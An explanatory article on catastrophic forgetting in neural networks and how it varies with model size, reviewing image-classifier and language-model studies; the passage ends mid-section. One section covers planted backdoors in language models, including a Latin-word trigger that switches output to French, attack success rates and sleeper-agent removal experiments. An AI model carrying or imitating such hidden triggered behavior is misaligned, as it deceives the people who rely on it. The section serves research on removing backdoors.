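# Why larger networks forget less under fine-tuning, and what this means for removing unwanted behaviors

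## What forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses much of its earlier ability as it trains on new data. A network computes its outputs from adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and training changes them step by step to lower a measure of error called the loss. All of the network's skills share the same weights, so a change that helps with new examples can spoil the answers to old ones. Unless the old examples come up again, nothing in the training corrects the damage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, in the small networks of that time. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes later findings of it in image classifiers, in systems that learn by trial and error, and in large language models.

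### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and at each stage the model can forget what it learned earlier. The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller and narrower dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 5 to 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens.

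In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, call this off-policy because the answers don't come from the model itself. On-policy training uses outputs the model has just produced. In reinforcement learning, which is on-policy, the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The scores may come from a second network that has learned human preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks, say, whether a sum is right. Preference training can also skip the scoring, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as fine-tuning the model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. A current model usually goes through several of these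 stages. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model family, went through pretraining, two further rounds of text prediction, SFT, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with rule-based scores.

Full-weight fine-tuning lets every parameter change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, LoRA of rank 8 trains two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, instead of all 16.8 million original entries. The evidence is mixed on whether training so few parameters reduces forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 205 million parameters on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full-weight fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues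 had earlier found that LoRA forgot less.

### Three ways to measure forgetting

The simplest measure of forgetting is how much accuracy on old tasks drops from before the new training to after it. Joshi and colleagues average this drop over nine kinds of task, from writing code to refusing harmful requests. When a model learns many tasks in a row, researchers often subtract its final accuracy on a task from its best earlier accuracy on that task, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) does.

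Average accuracy can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 10 answers have changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy has not dropped, even though the model now gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore measure forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong. They also subtract the share expected from guessing alone. On a test with four options, a model with 80% accuracy gets about 6.7% of all questions right by luck. If 30% of its answers are wrong after training, we would expect about 2% of all questions (0.067 × 0.30) to go from right to wrong by chance.

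Even when a model's answer flips from right to wrong, the model may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model with heavy extra training on code might answer a question about American presidents with a passage of code that contained the answer. A better prompt recovers some of these apparent losses. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites work in which brief training on a few old examples restored a lost ability. This is a serious concern for removing unwanted behaviors, because a behavior that is only hidden may return just as quickly.

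Another measure is the rise in pretraining loss. Bethune and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on text of the kind it saw in pretraining and record how much worse it predicts. This measure detects shifts in probability that are too small to change a test answer. If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.10, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 10%. Marek and colleagues convert such rises into an equivalent reduction in pretraining text. For example, a fine-tuned model may predict no better than one pretrained on 10% less text. But outsiders seldom have a commercial model's pretraining text, and an average over all text cannot show which ability got worse.

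Neither number shows whether the model learned the new task. A model that learns nothing also forgets nothing, so a small loss on the old task may only mean that the model learned little. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, dealt with this by plotting accuracy on the old task against accuracy on the new one. They trained image classifiers first on five kinds of picture (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer) and then on five more, using many learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and testing at many points during training. Each test gives one point on the plot, and the outer edge of these points is the forgetting frontier, the best old-task performance reachable at each level of new-task performance.

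An invented case shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A small and a large model both score 90% on an old task, and someone fine-tunes both with identical settings. The small model ends at 86% on the old task and 70% on the new one. The large model ends at 82% and 85%. Judged by the accuracy drop, the small model forgets 4 points and the large one 8, so the small model looks like the better keeper of old skills. Then the experimenter repeats the training with many learning rates and run lengths, and writes down the best results:

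| New-task accuracy reached | Best old-task accuracy, small model | Best old-task accuracy, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 89% |
| 80% | 79% | 87% |
| 85% | 70% | 84% |

The large model forgets less at every level of new learning, which reverses the ranking. Its original run was also 2 points below its own frontier, because gentler settings reach the same 85% with less forgetting.

Real runs can fall short of the frontier by more than that. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to choose and call software tools, the settings with the highest tool score caused severe forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the tool task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. A single run of each of two models is therefore weak evidence about which one forgets more.

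Matching models on new-task gain is still not enough to isolate the effect of size. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen models whose gains on a new task were fairly close, at 7.1, 6.0 and 7.8 points, but notes that the models also differed in generation and learning rate. On a frontier plot, a model that starts out better at the old task will tend to sit higher even if it loses as much. Ramasesh and colleagues checked for this when they compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, by stopping the pretrained networks' old-task training early so that both kinds started out equally good at the old task. Plotting a frontier also takes dozens of runs, instead of the one needed to measure an accuracy drop, and most studies of language models have not done it.

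### What one training step does to an old task

A short calculation shows where the damage comes from. Write $L_A$ for the loss on old task A, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two tasks' losses. A gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step on new task B with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_B$. Expanding $L_A$ around $\theta$ to second order gives the change in A's loss:

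$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B$$

The gradient term, $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, depends on the directions of the two tasks' gradients. If they point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and training on B lowers A's loss. If they point in opposed directions, training on B raises it. In the curvature term, $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, and $g_B^{\top} H_A\, g_B$ measures how sharply that loss curves upward along B's gradient.

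When the network has already learned A well, the curvature term dominates. Training on A stops near a minimum of $L_A$, where $g_A$ and its dot product with any other vector are close to zero, but the loss still curves upward. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) drops the gradient term for this reason.

In an invented example, the learning rate is 0.01, the dot product is −0.02 and the curvature along B's gradient is 40. The gradient term adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to A's loss, and the curvature term adds ½ × 0.0001 × 40 = 0.002, ten times as much. Tripling the learning rate to 0.03 triples the gradient term to 0.0006, but it increases the curvature term ninefold, to 0.018, because that term contains the square of the learning rate. If the network had only half learned A and the dot product were −2, the gradient term at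 the original learning rate would be 0.02, which is larger than the curvature term.

The factor of nine applies to a single step, and not necessarily to a whole run. Three steps of 0.01 in the same direction end at the same weights as one step of 0.03, so they cause the same forgetting. If the three small steps go in unrelated directions instead, the increases in A's loss from curvature add up to 0.006. A low learning rate protects A to the extent that the small steps change direction as B's gradient changes, or that the run stops closer to where it began. For a complete run, Mirzadeh and colleagues replace the single step with the total displacement of the weights, $\Delta$, and estimate forgetting as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H_A \Delta$. This estimate is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of $\Delta$.

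How close a run comes to that ceiling depends on the direction in which the weights move. Most directions in a trained network's weight space are nearly flat for the old task, so a change that ignored the old task would do little harm. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 10% of the update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. This made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change of the same length would have, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested treating the update as roughly random. It happened even when the old task was recognizing pictures and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. In the same experiments, the curvature estimate tracked the early rise in old-task loss, while the gradient term captured little of it and sometimes had the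 wrong sign.

These networks are small, and local formulas become less accurate as training continues. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) built a linear model of how small weight changes affect individual facts in language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Its predictions for small test changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the linear model. The one-step formula is best used to explain why learning rate, curvature and direction matter, and it cannot forecast how much a given model will forget.

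### When forgetting is the aim

The old task A can also be an unwanted behavior. Many such behaviors are conditional policies, meaning that the model shows them only when its input meets some condition. *Gaperon* (2025) built a harmless example into a family of French-English language models by adding 25,600 English passages to their pretraining text. Each passage contains a sequence of three Latin words and then continues in French. The finished models continue English text in English until the Latin words appear, then switch to French.

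The Latin words are the trigger, the input feature that switches the policy on. The policy is also a backdoor, because someone planted it on purpose. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. For the version with 8 billion parameters, this was 98.9% on 1,000 test documents. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) pairs attack success rate with clean accuracy, the share of correct answers when the trigger is absent. A drop in clean accuracy would make a backdoor easier to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the switch to French because language choice is easy to measure, and because planting something harmful can degrade a model's behavior well beyond the triggered inputs.

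A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test remedies on it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the term from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve a similar purpose. Unlike with a fault that arose by accident, the experimenter knows what triggers the fault and can measure its removal by counting how often the trigger still works.

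Removing a conditional policy amounts to making the network forget it. The attack success rate then replaces old-task accuracy as the measure of forgetting, but now lower is better. Like the accuracy drop, it needs a second measurement alongside it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that wrecking the model can also bring the rate to zero, so in its experiments a backdoor counted as removed only if scores for general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics held up reasonably well. The loss of useful ability that a removal method causes is its capability cost.

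In the same post, tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps that one kind of training needed to stop a planted behavior by more than a factor of ten. Higher rates also worked better when the experimenters held the product of rate and steps constant, as one would expect if small steps change direction and partly cancel. They did not establish the mechanism. In one of their models, with 8 billion parameters, the planted behavior survived both kinds of training they tried.

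The calculation above applies equally to the loss of a useful skill and the loss of an unwanted behavior. If larger networks do forget less, as Ramasesh and colleagues reported for image classifiers, they might also retain a planted or accidental behavior through later training. However, new data often happen to exercise an old skill, whereas a triggered behavior may never come up, so that no example either rewards or corrects it. Experiments are needed to determine whether size protects such a behavior as it protects a skill, and what kind of training can remove the behavior while preserving the skill.

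## How forgetting changes with the number of parameters

The claim that larger networks forget less comes mainly from image-classifier experiments that Ramasesh and colleagues published in 2022. Other researchers have since made the comparison on language models up to nearly a thousand times larger, with mixed results.

### Image classifiers

Ramasesh and colleagues compared three vision transformers, with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters, and five ResNets, with 14.0 to 62.6 million. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. ResNets are an older design built from stacked image filters. Every network first learned to sort the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21k into about 26,000 categories, going through the collection 90 times. The amount of pretraining was therefore the same at every size, which is rare in later studies.

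Each network then learned the two five-category picture tasks in turn, with four learning rates on the second task for the transformers and six for the ResNets. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task while learning the second. The largest lost less than 0.5%, even though it started at 99.4% accuracy and the smallest at 95.3%. The ResNets' frontiers also improved with size. In earlier work on the same kind of task pair, an 18-layer ResNet lost close to 40%, and still lost 5% when it could rehearse old examples.

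The trend also held on six other picture collections, though less regularly among the smaller ResNets. These collections included clip art and photographs of house numbers, which look little like ImageNet-21k. For each collection, the researchers fitted a power law to the best average error on the two tasks. For the transformers, the error fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.31}$ on house numbers and $N^{-0.99}$ on flowers. An exponent of −0.40, as on birds and cars, means that ten times as many parameters cut the error by 60%. These exponents are weaker evidence about forgetting than the frontiers, because the average error also falls when a larger network is simply better at both tasks.

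Larger ResNets forgot less only if they had been pretrained. ResNets that started from random weights had nearly the same frontier at every size. Pretrained ResNets that began with the same accuracy on the old task as these forgot far less, and the larger ones forgot less than the smaller ones. The test covered only ResNets because a vision transformer without pretraining could not get past 75% accuracy even on a five-category task.

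The 19.6-million-parameter transformer's frontier also kept improving as pretraining increased from 50,000 to 250,000 steps. A network pretrained on one-sixteenth of the pictures still lost only about 3% on the old task. The researchers also found that larger pretrained networks represent different categories with less overlap, and suggested that this partly explains why they forget less.

An appendix to the paper measures how much the networks forget the pretraining task, and there the benefit of size is less consistent. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the smallest ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet-21k fell from 37.9% to 0.01%, and the largest one's from 44.6% to 0.27%. The largest ResNet lost more percentage points, 44 against 38, because it started higher and both networks lost almost all their accuracy. Among the transformers, the smallest fell from 27.2% to 0.9%, while the largest fell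 only from 47.7% to 30.2%. The largest transformer still lost over a third of its accuracy on this broad task, although it had barely forgotten its first small task.

The same paper includes a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, trained on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best joint accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. But larger language models predict nearly all text better, so joint accuracy would rise with size even if every model forgot equally. In 2022, the evidence that larger networks forget less was strong for pretrained image classifiers but thin for language models.

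### A scaling law for language models

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting in language models as the rise in pretraining loss. They pretrained five models, with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, called domains, using five amounts of text per domain. They also mixed in pretraining text at five rates, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They took the model from each run when its loss on unseen text from the new domain was lowest, so every model had learned the new domain about as well as it could from the available text.

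A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many runs, that relates loss to quantities such as model size. Theirs is

$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{pt}^{0}$ and $L_{pt}$ are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and $p$ is the fraction of pretraining text in the mixture. The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each domain. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly forgetting falls as the number of parameters increases, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it grows with the amount of new text. $A$ scales the whole fraction, $B$ measures how much the mixed-in pretraining text reduces forgetting, and $E$ is a rise in loss that occurs at every model size.

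For scientific papers from the arXiv repository, the fitted values are $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$, $A = 1523$, $B = 544$ and $E = 0.06$. Doubling the number of parameters then cuts the size-dependent term by 40%, and ten times as much new text doubles it. With 3 million fine-tuning tokens the formula gives these rises in pretraining loss:

| Parameters | Size-dependent term, no mixing | Total rise, no mixing | Size-dependent term, 1% mixed in | Total rise, 1% mixed in |
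|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.078 | 0.14 |
| 334 million | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.024 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

The size-dependent term is about 13 times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, but the total rise is only about four times smaller because $E$ stays the same. Bethune and colleagues trace $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps that lower the loss, and fine-tuning at a higher rate, even on pretraining text, undoes some of that reduction. The total rises correspond to the average probability of the correct next token falling by about 31% in the smallest model and 8% in the largest.

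Mixing in 1% of pretraining text divides the size-dependent term by about four at every size. The factor is $(1 + 544 \times 0.01)^{0.74} = 6.44^{0.74}$, or roughly 3.97. In the formula, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 6.44, so a 41-million-parameter model fine-tuned with 1% pretraining text forgets about as much as a 264-million-parameter model fine-tuned with none. In one typical run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by its best point, and the mixing barely affected its loss on the new domain.

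The formula's average error for the arXiv domain is 0.48% of the loss. On a loss of 3, that would be about 0.014, which is small beside the 0.31 of the smallest model but more than half of the largest model's 0.024. The law therefore describes the steep fall among small models well, and says less about how much forgetting remains in the largest. <br>

The five models also differed in pretraining and learning rate. Bethune and colleagues pretrained the larger models on more tokens, from 5.1 billion for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. They fine-tuned every model at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining learning rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The lower rate for the larger models cannot account for most of the trend, because the size-dependent term had already fallen from 0.31 to 0.066 among the three models with equal rates.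 The difference in pretraining is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it varied across all five sizes.

Marek and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size. They pretrained small language models of several sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish text to the same target loss. The larger models forgot less, and this can't be because they started out better on the old text or learned less of the new text. However, larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so they also had less pretraining, which may explain some of the difference. In the same study, models of a fixed size forgot less when they had less pretraining, the reverse of what Ramasesh and colleagues saw in image classifiers. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so the result may not carry over to models in practical use.

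### Conflicting results from larger language models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported an early contrary result in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models already trained to follow instructions, with 1.1, 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. They trained each model at the same learning rate on five writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. After each task they tested the model's general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and averaged the share of its original score it had lost.

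The larger models lost more. The average loss in general knowledge rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest, in reasoning from 6.7% to 13.6%, and in reading from 18.0% to 26.8%. A second family, mT0, showed the same pattern between 1.2 and 3.7 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger models lost more because they had started with higher scores.

Two years later, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found a stronger version of the same trend in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to train instruction-following Qwen2.5 models on close variants of the five writing tasks, one task at a time, with 1,000 examples per task and the same learning rate for all model sizes. Averaged over six general tests, the models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 9.3, 14.4, 17.1 and 20.9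 points. Their gains on the new tasks were similar, between 2.1 and 2.9 points on a scale that compares a model's answer with a reference answer.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of sizes and found no consistent trend. They fine-tuned seven instruction-following models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data, using SFT and the preference method DPO. Their 28 benchmarks measured knowledge as well as habits such as answer length. A model's family often mattered more than its size. After SFT on the legal data, answers became 39.3% less wordy in the Gemma family and 35.8% in Llama, but only 3.4% in Qwen.

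Smaller models did tend to lose more of some individual abilities. They lost more of the ability to cite sources correctly, and the small and medium models had the largest losses in mathematics. But the comparison covers seven models from three families, so each family has only two or three sizes. The 80-billion-parameter model also differs from the rest because it is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. A modest effect of size could go unnoticed in such a comparison.

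Results from machine translation support Ramasesh and colleagues. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned models on some languages and tested them on translation directions absent from the fine-tuning data. They compared M2M-124 translation models with 0.2 and 0.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion. In both pairs, the larger model forgot less.

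With 54 million sentence pairs of new data, for example, the small M2M-124 model lost 7.5 points of translation quality on new combinations of languages it had seen in fine-tuning, while the larger one improved. Both models, however, got much worse at translating into languages missing from the new data. Liu and Niehues also fine-tuned on different amounts of data from a single source, between 12,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair, and forgetting grew with each increase. In the formula of Bethune and colleagues, forgetting is also greater in smaller models and with more new data.

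Harmon and colleagues compared models that developers had released with the versions from before their latest round of training. Larger models usually forgot somewhat less, whether the training was on code, on following instructions, or on small sets of worked reasoning. After heavy training on reasoning, no single factor explained the results. These comparisons reflect what happens in practice, but the developers chose the data and settings for each model, so the effect of size is mixed with many other effects.

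### Does the measure explain the conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure losses. Luo and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, which has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Their four models started between 27.2% and 33.1%, and all fell to about the level of guessing, between 23.8% and 25.6%. The model with the highest starting score therefore had the largest drop, just as the largest ResNet did on ImageNet-21k. The test could not have shown that a larger model kept more, because no model kept a measurable amount.

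Reading comprehension is more informative, because all four models stayed above chance. These questions also have four options, so the points above 25% give a rough measure of real ability. Applying this correction, which follows the approach of Harmon and colleagues, to the scores that Luo and colleagues published gives:

| BLOOMZ parameters | Reading score before | Reading score after | Points lost | Share of above-chance score kept |
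|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 9.5 | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 12.6 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 15.7 | 34% |

The largest model lost more points than the smallest but kept a larger share of its original ability. With the same correction for guessing, the models kept 50% to 71% of their ability on the reasoning tests, where guessing averages about 37%, and the share did not consistently rise or fall with size. The study is still good evidence that fine-tuning can cause severe forgetting, but it does not establish that larger models forget more.

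The choice of unit also reverses the ranking in Bethune and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning raised pretraining loss less in their larger models, but undoing the increase would take more computing time, because each training step requires more computation in a large model. A company paying for the repair might reasonably consider the larger model's forgetting worse.

A higher starting score cannot explain the results of Riemer and colleagues in the same way. Fine-tuning lowered their 14-billion-parameter model's score from 68.3 to 47.4, which is below the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning (49.1) and the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning (48.1). The loss grew from 19.2% of the starting score in the smallest model to 30.6% in the largest. If guessing accounts for roughly 20 points of the average, the loss of real ability still grew from about 33% to 43%.

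The mix of tests may matter more here. Two of the six ask the model to write code or follow detailed instructions, and a model can fail these by answering in the wrong style. In their own experiments, Joshi and colleagues found that most of the lost performance came from tests in which the model had to write out an answer. In an extreme case, Liu and Niehues found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered in the correct language only 22% of the time on new language combinations. The figure was 82% when they wrote both the training and test instructions in the target language. If larger models do especially well on tests of written answers, a change of style would lower their scores more, even if they lost no more knowledge than smaller models. Settling this would take separate results for each test at each size, not just the six-test average.

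### Do the learning rate or the training data explain it?

Ramasesh and colleagues tried several learning rates on every image classifier, whereas Luo, Riemer and Thede and their respective colleagues each kept the same settings across model sizes. Shared settings may be harsher for a large model, since developers usually pretrain larger models at lower learning rates, as Bethune and colleagues did. Riemer and colleagues chose their rate in trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, so it may have been too high for the 14-billion-parameter model.

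Riemer and colleagues also tested two remedies, and the results show how far their plain runs were from the best available trade-off. One remedy was replay, mixing in general web text similar to what the models saw in pretraining. The other was a KL penalty, which adds to the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Four amounts of replay and four strengths of penalty, counting zero for each, give 16 settings per model. Picking the setting with the least forgetting at a required new-task gain gives a rough forgetting frontier:

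| Qwen2.5 parameters | Old-task points lost, plain fine-tuning | Fewest points lost with a new-task gain of at least 2.0 | Fewest points lost with a new-task gain of at least 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 billion | 17.1 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 20.9 | −0.2 | 3.3 |

A negative number means that the old-task score rose slightly. With a required gain of 2.0, the two larger models lost nothing and the smaller ones lost less than a point. With a required gain of 2.5, the larger models again lost more, but the gap between the largest and the smallest was 2.4 points, compared with 11.6 in plain fine-tuning. Most of the larger models' apparent disadvantage therefore came from one poor choice of settings. All 16 settings used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rest is real or would disappear with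 a lower rate.

Other evidence on the learning rate is suggestive but incomplete. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, suitable settings again avoided most forgetting. But using the same learning rate for all sizes does not always put larger models at a disadvantage. The largest BLOOMZ model kept the largest share of its reading ability when a shared rate was used, and Thede and colleagues, who also used a shared rate, found that larger models did not generally do worse. It is therefore plausible that the Qwen2.5 results arose because the shared rate suited some sizes better than others, but this explanation does not apply to large models in general.

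The training data may also have mattered. Image classifiers don't write answers, and the models that Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned kept predicting ordinary text, much as in pretraining. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, models that already had a settled way of answering were trained to imitate short reference answers from existing datasets. A larger model's own answers may differ more from these references, so imitating them may change the model more. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) did find that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, causes considerably less forgetting than SFT.

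Unfamiliar text alone does not reverse the effect of size. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models on a collection of mathematics problems, which differed greatly from the pretraining text, and on English Wikipedia, which was close to it. With 3 million tokens of mathematics, the size-dependent term in their formula is 0.64 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. For Wikipedia, the values are 0.10 and 0.016. The mathematics caused more forgetting at both sizes, but the larger model still forgot less. If the data explain the Qwen2.5 results, the cause must be something more specific than unfamiliar text, such as a clash between the reference answers and the models' trained style.

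Prior training in following instructions does not account for the conflict either, since it was associated with less forgetting in one model family and more in another. Luo and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models with and without this training. LLaMA lost 34.6% of its general-knowledge score, while Alpaca, its instruction-trained version, lost 18.1%. BLOOM lost 13.5%, while BLOOMZ, its instruction-trained version, lost 18.4%.

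In the Qwen2.5 experiments, models trained with a KL penalty of 0.01 and no replay lost 1.8, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0 points, in order of size, and the trend disappeared. This fits both remaining explanations, a high learning rate and an unfamiliar style of answer, because the penalty limits how far a model's outputs can move in either case. Separating the two would require training models of each size on reference answers and on their own answers, each over a range of learning rates.

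## Why a wider network can disturb old skills less

A network can grow wider, with more units in each layer, or deeper, with more layers. Each unit computes one number from its input, and a layer's numbers are the features that the next layer uses. Researchers have proposed three reasons why a larger network, and a wider one in particular, might forget less. Its features for different tasks may overlap less, its features may change less during training, or it may have spare capacity for new skills. Most of the evidence comes from small image networks.

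### Less overlap between tasks

The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When the network trains on an example from a new task B, gradient descent changes these weights in proportion to that example's features. The output for an example from an old task A then shifts in proportion to the inner product of the two examples' feature vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), the inner product is zero and the output for the old example does not change.

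In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to orthogonal. Given two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. The inner product is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The typical inner product is 0.1 with 100 features and 0.01 with 10,000. If the feature vectors have equal length, a step that shifts B's output by 1 shifts A's output by about 0.1 in the narrower network and 0.01 in the wider one.

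Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between whole sets of pictures with a quantity called the trace overlap:

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{AB}^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AA}\Sigma_{AA}^{\top})\;\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{BB}\Sigma_{BB}^{\top})}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{AB}$ holds the inner product of every A example's features with every B example's features, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is therefore the sum of the squared inner products between the two sets. The denominator rescales it so that 0 means orthogonal features and 1 means the two sets occupy the same directions in the same proportions. If all of A's features lie along one direction and all of B's along another, $S_{AB}$ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For random directions, it averages $1/d$, or 0.01 with 100 features.

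Real networks have much more overlap than this. In a 101-layer ResNet, the average overlap between categories from the two tasks was 0.907 when the network started from random weights and 0.466 when it was pretrained. One reason is that many image networks set negative features to zero. Two random vectors treated this way have a cosine of about 0.32, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Overlap fell with size in the pretrained networks, but the $1/\sqrt{d}$ argument cannot explain the drop in the ResNets. The five ResNets differ in depth but not width, so their last layers all have the same number of features. In networks trained from scratch, overlap showed no clear trend with size. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more here than the number of dimensions.

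Earlier work that Ramasesh and colleagues cite found the most forgetting at intermediate overlap, so a fall in overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 may not reduce forgetting by itself. To show that overlap causes forgetting, an experiment would have to change the overlap while keeping network size fixed.

### Smaller changes to each weight

Suppose a network's output is the sum of $N$ weighted features, each 1 or −1, divided by $\sqrt{N}$, which keeps the output at a similar size for any width when the weights start out random. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the direction that helps. Each move adds $1/N$ to the output, so all $N$ together add 1. With 100 features, each weight moves by 0.1, and with 10,000, by 0.01. The weights start at a size of about 1, so in the wide network they hardly change. The same reasoning applies to the weights in earlier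 layers, so the features hardly change either.

This is the lazy regime, in which a network learns a new task mostly by recombining the features it already has. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the features change substantially. Width is only one influence on which regime a network is in. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) illustrates how the same network can train in either regime depending on how its output is scaled. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) links smaller initial weights with feature learning.

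The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training on one example moves the output for another. For an old example $x_A$, a small step on task B with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta f(x_A) \approx \eta \sum_{x_B} K(x_A, x_B)\,\big(y_B - f(x_B)\big), \qquad K(x_A, x_B) = \nabla_\theta f(x_A)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_B)$$

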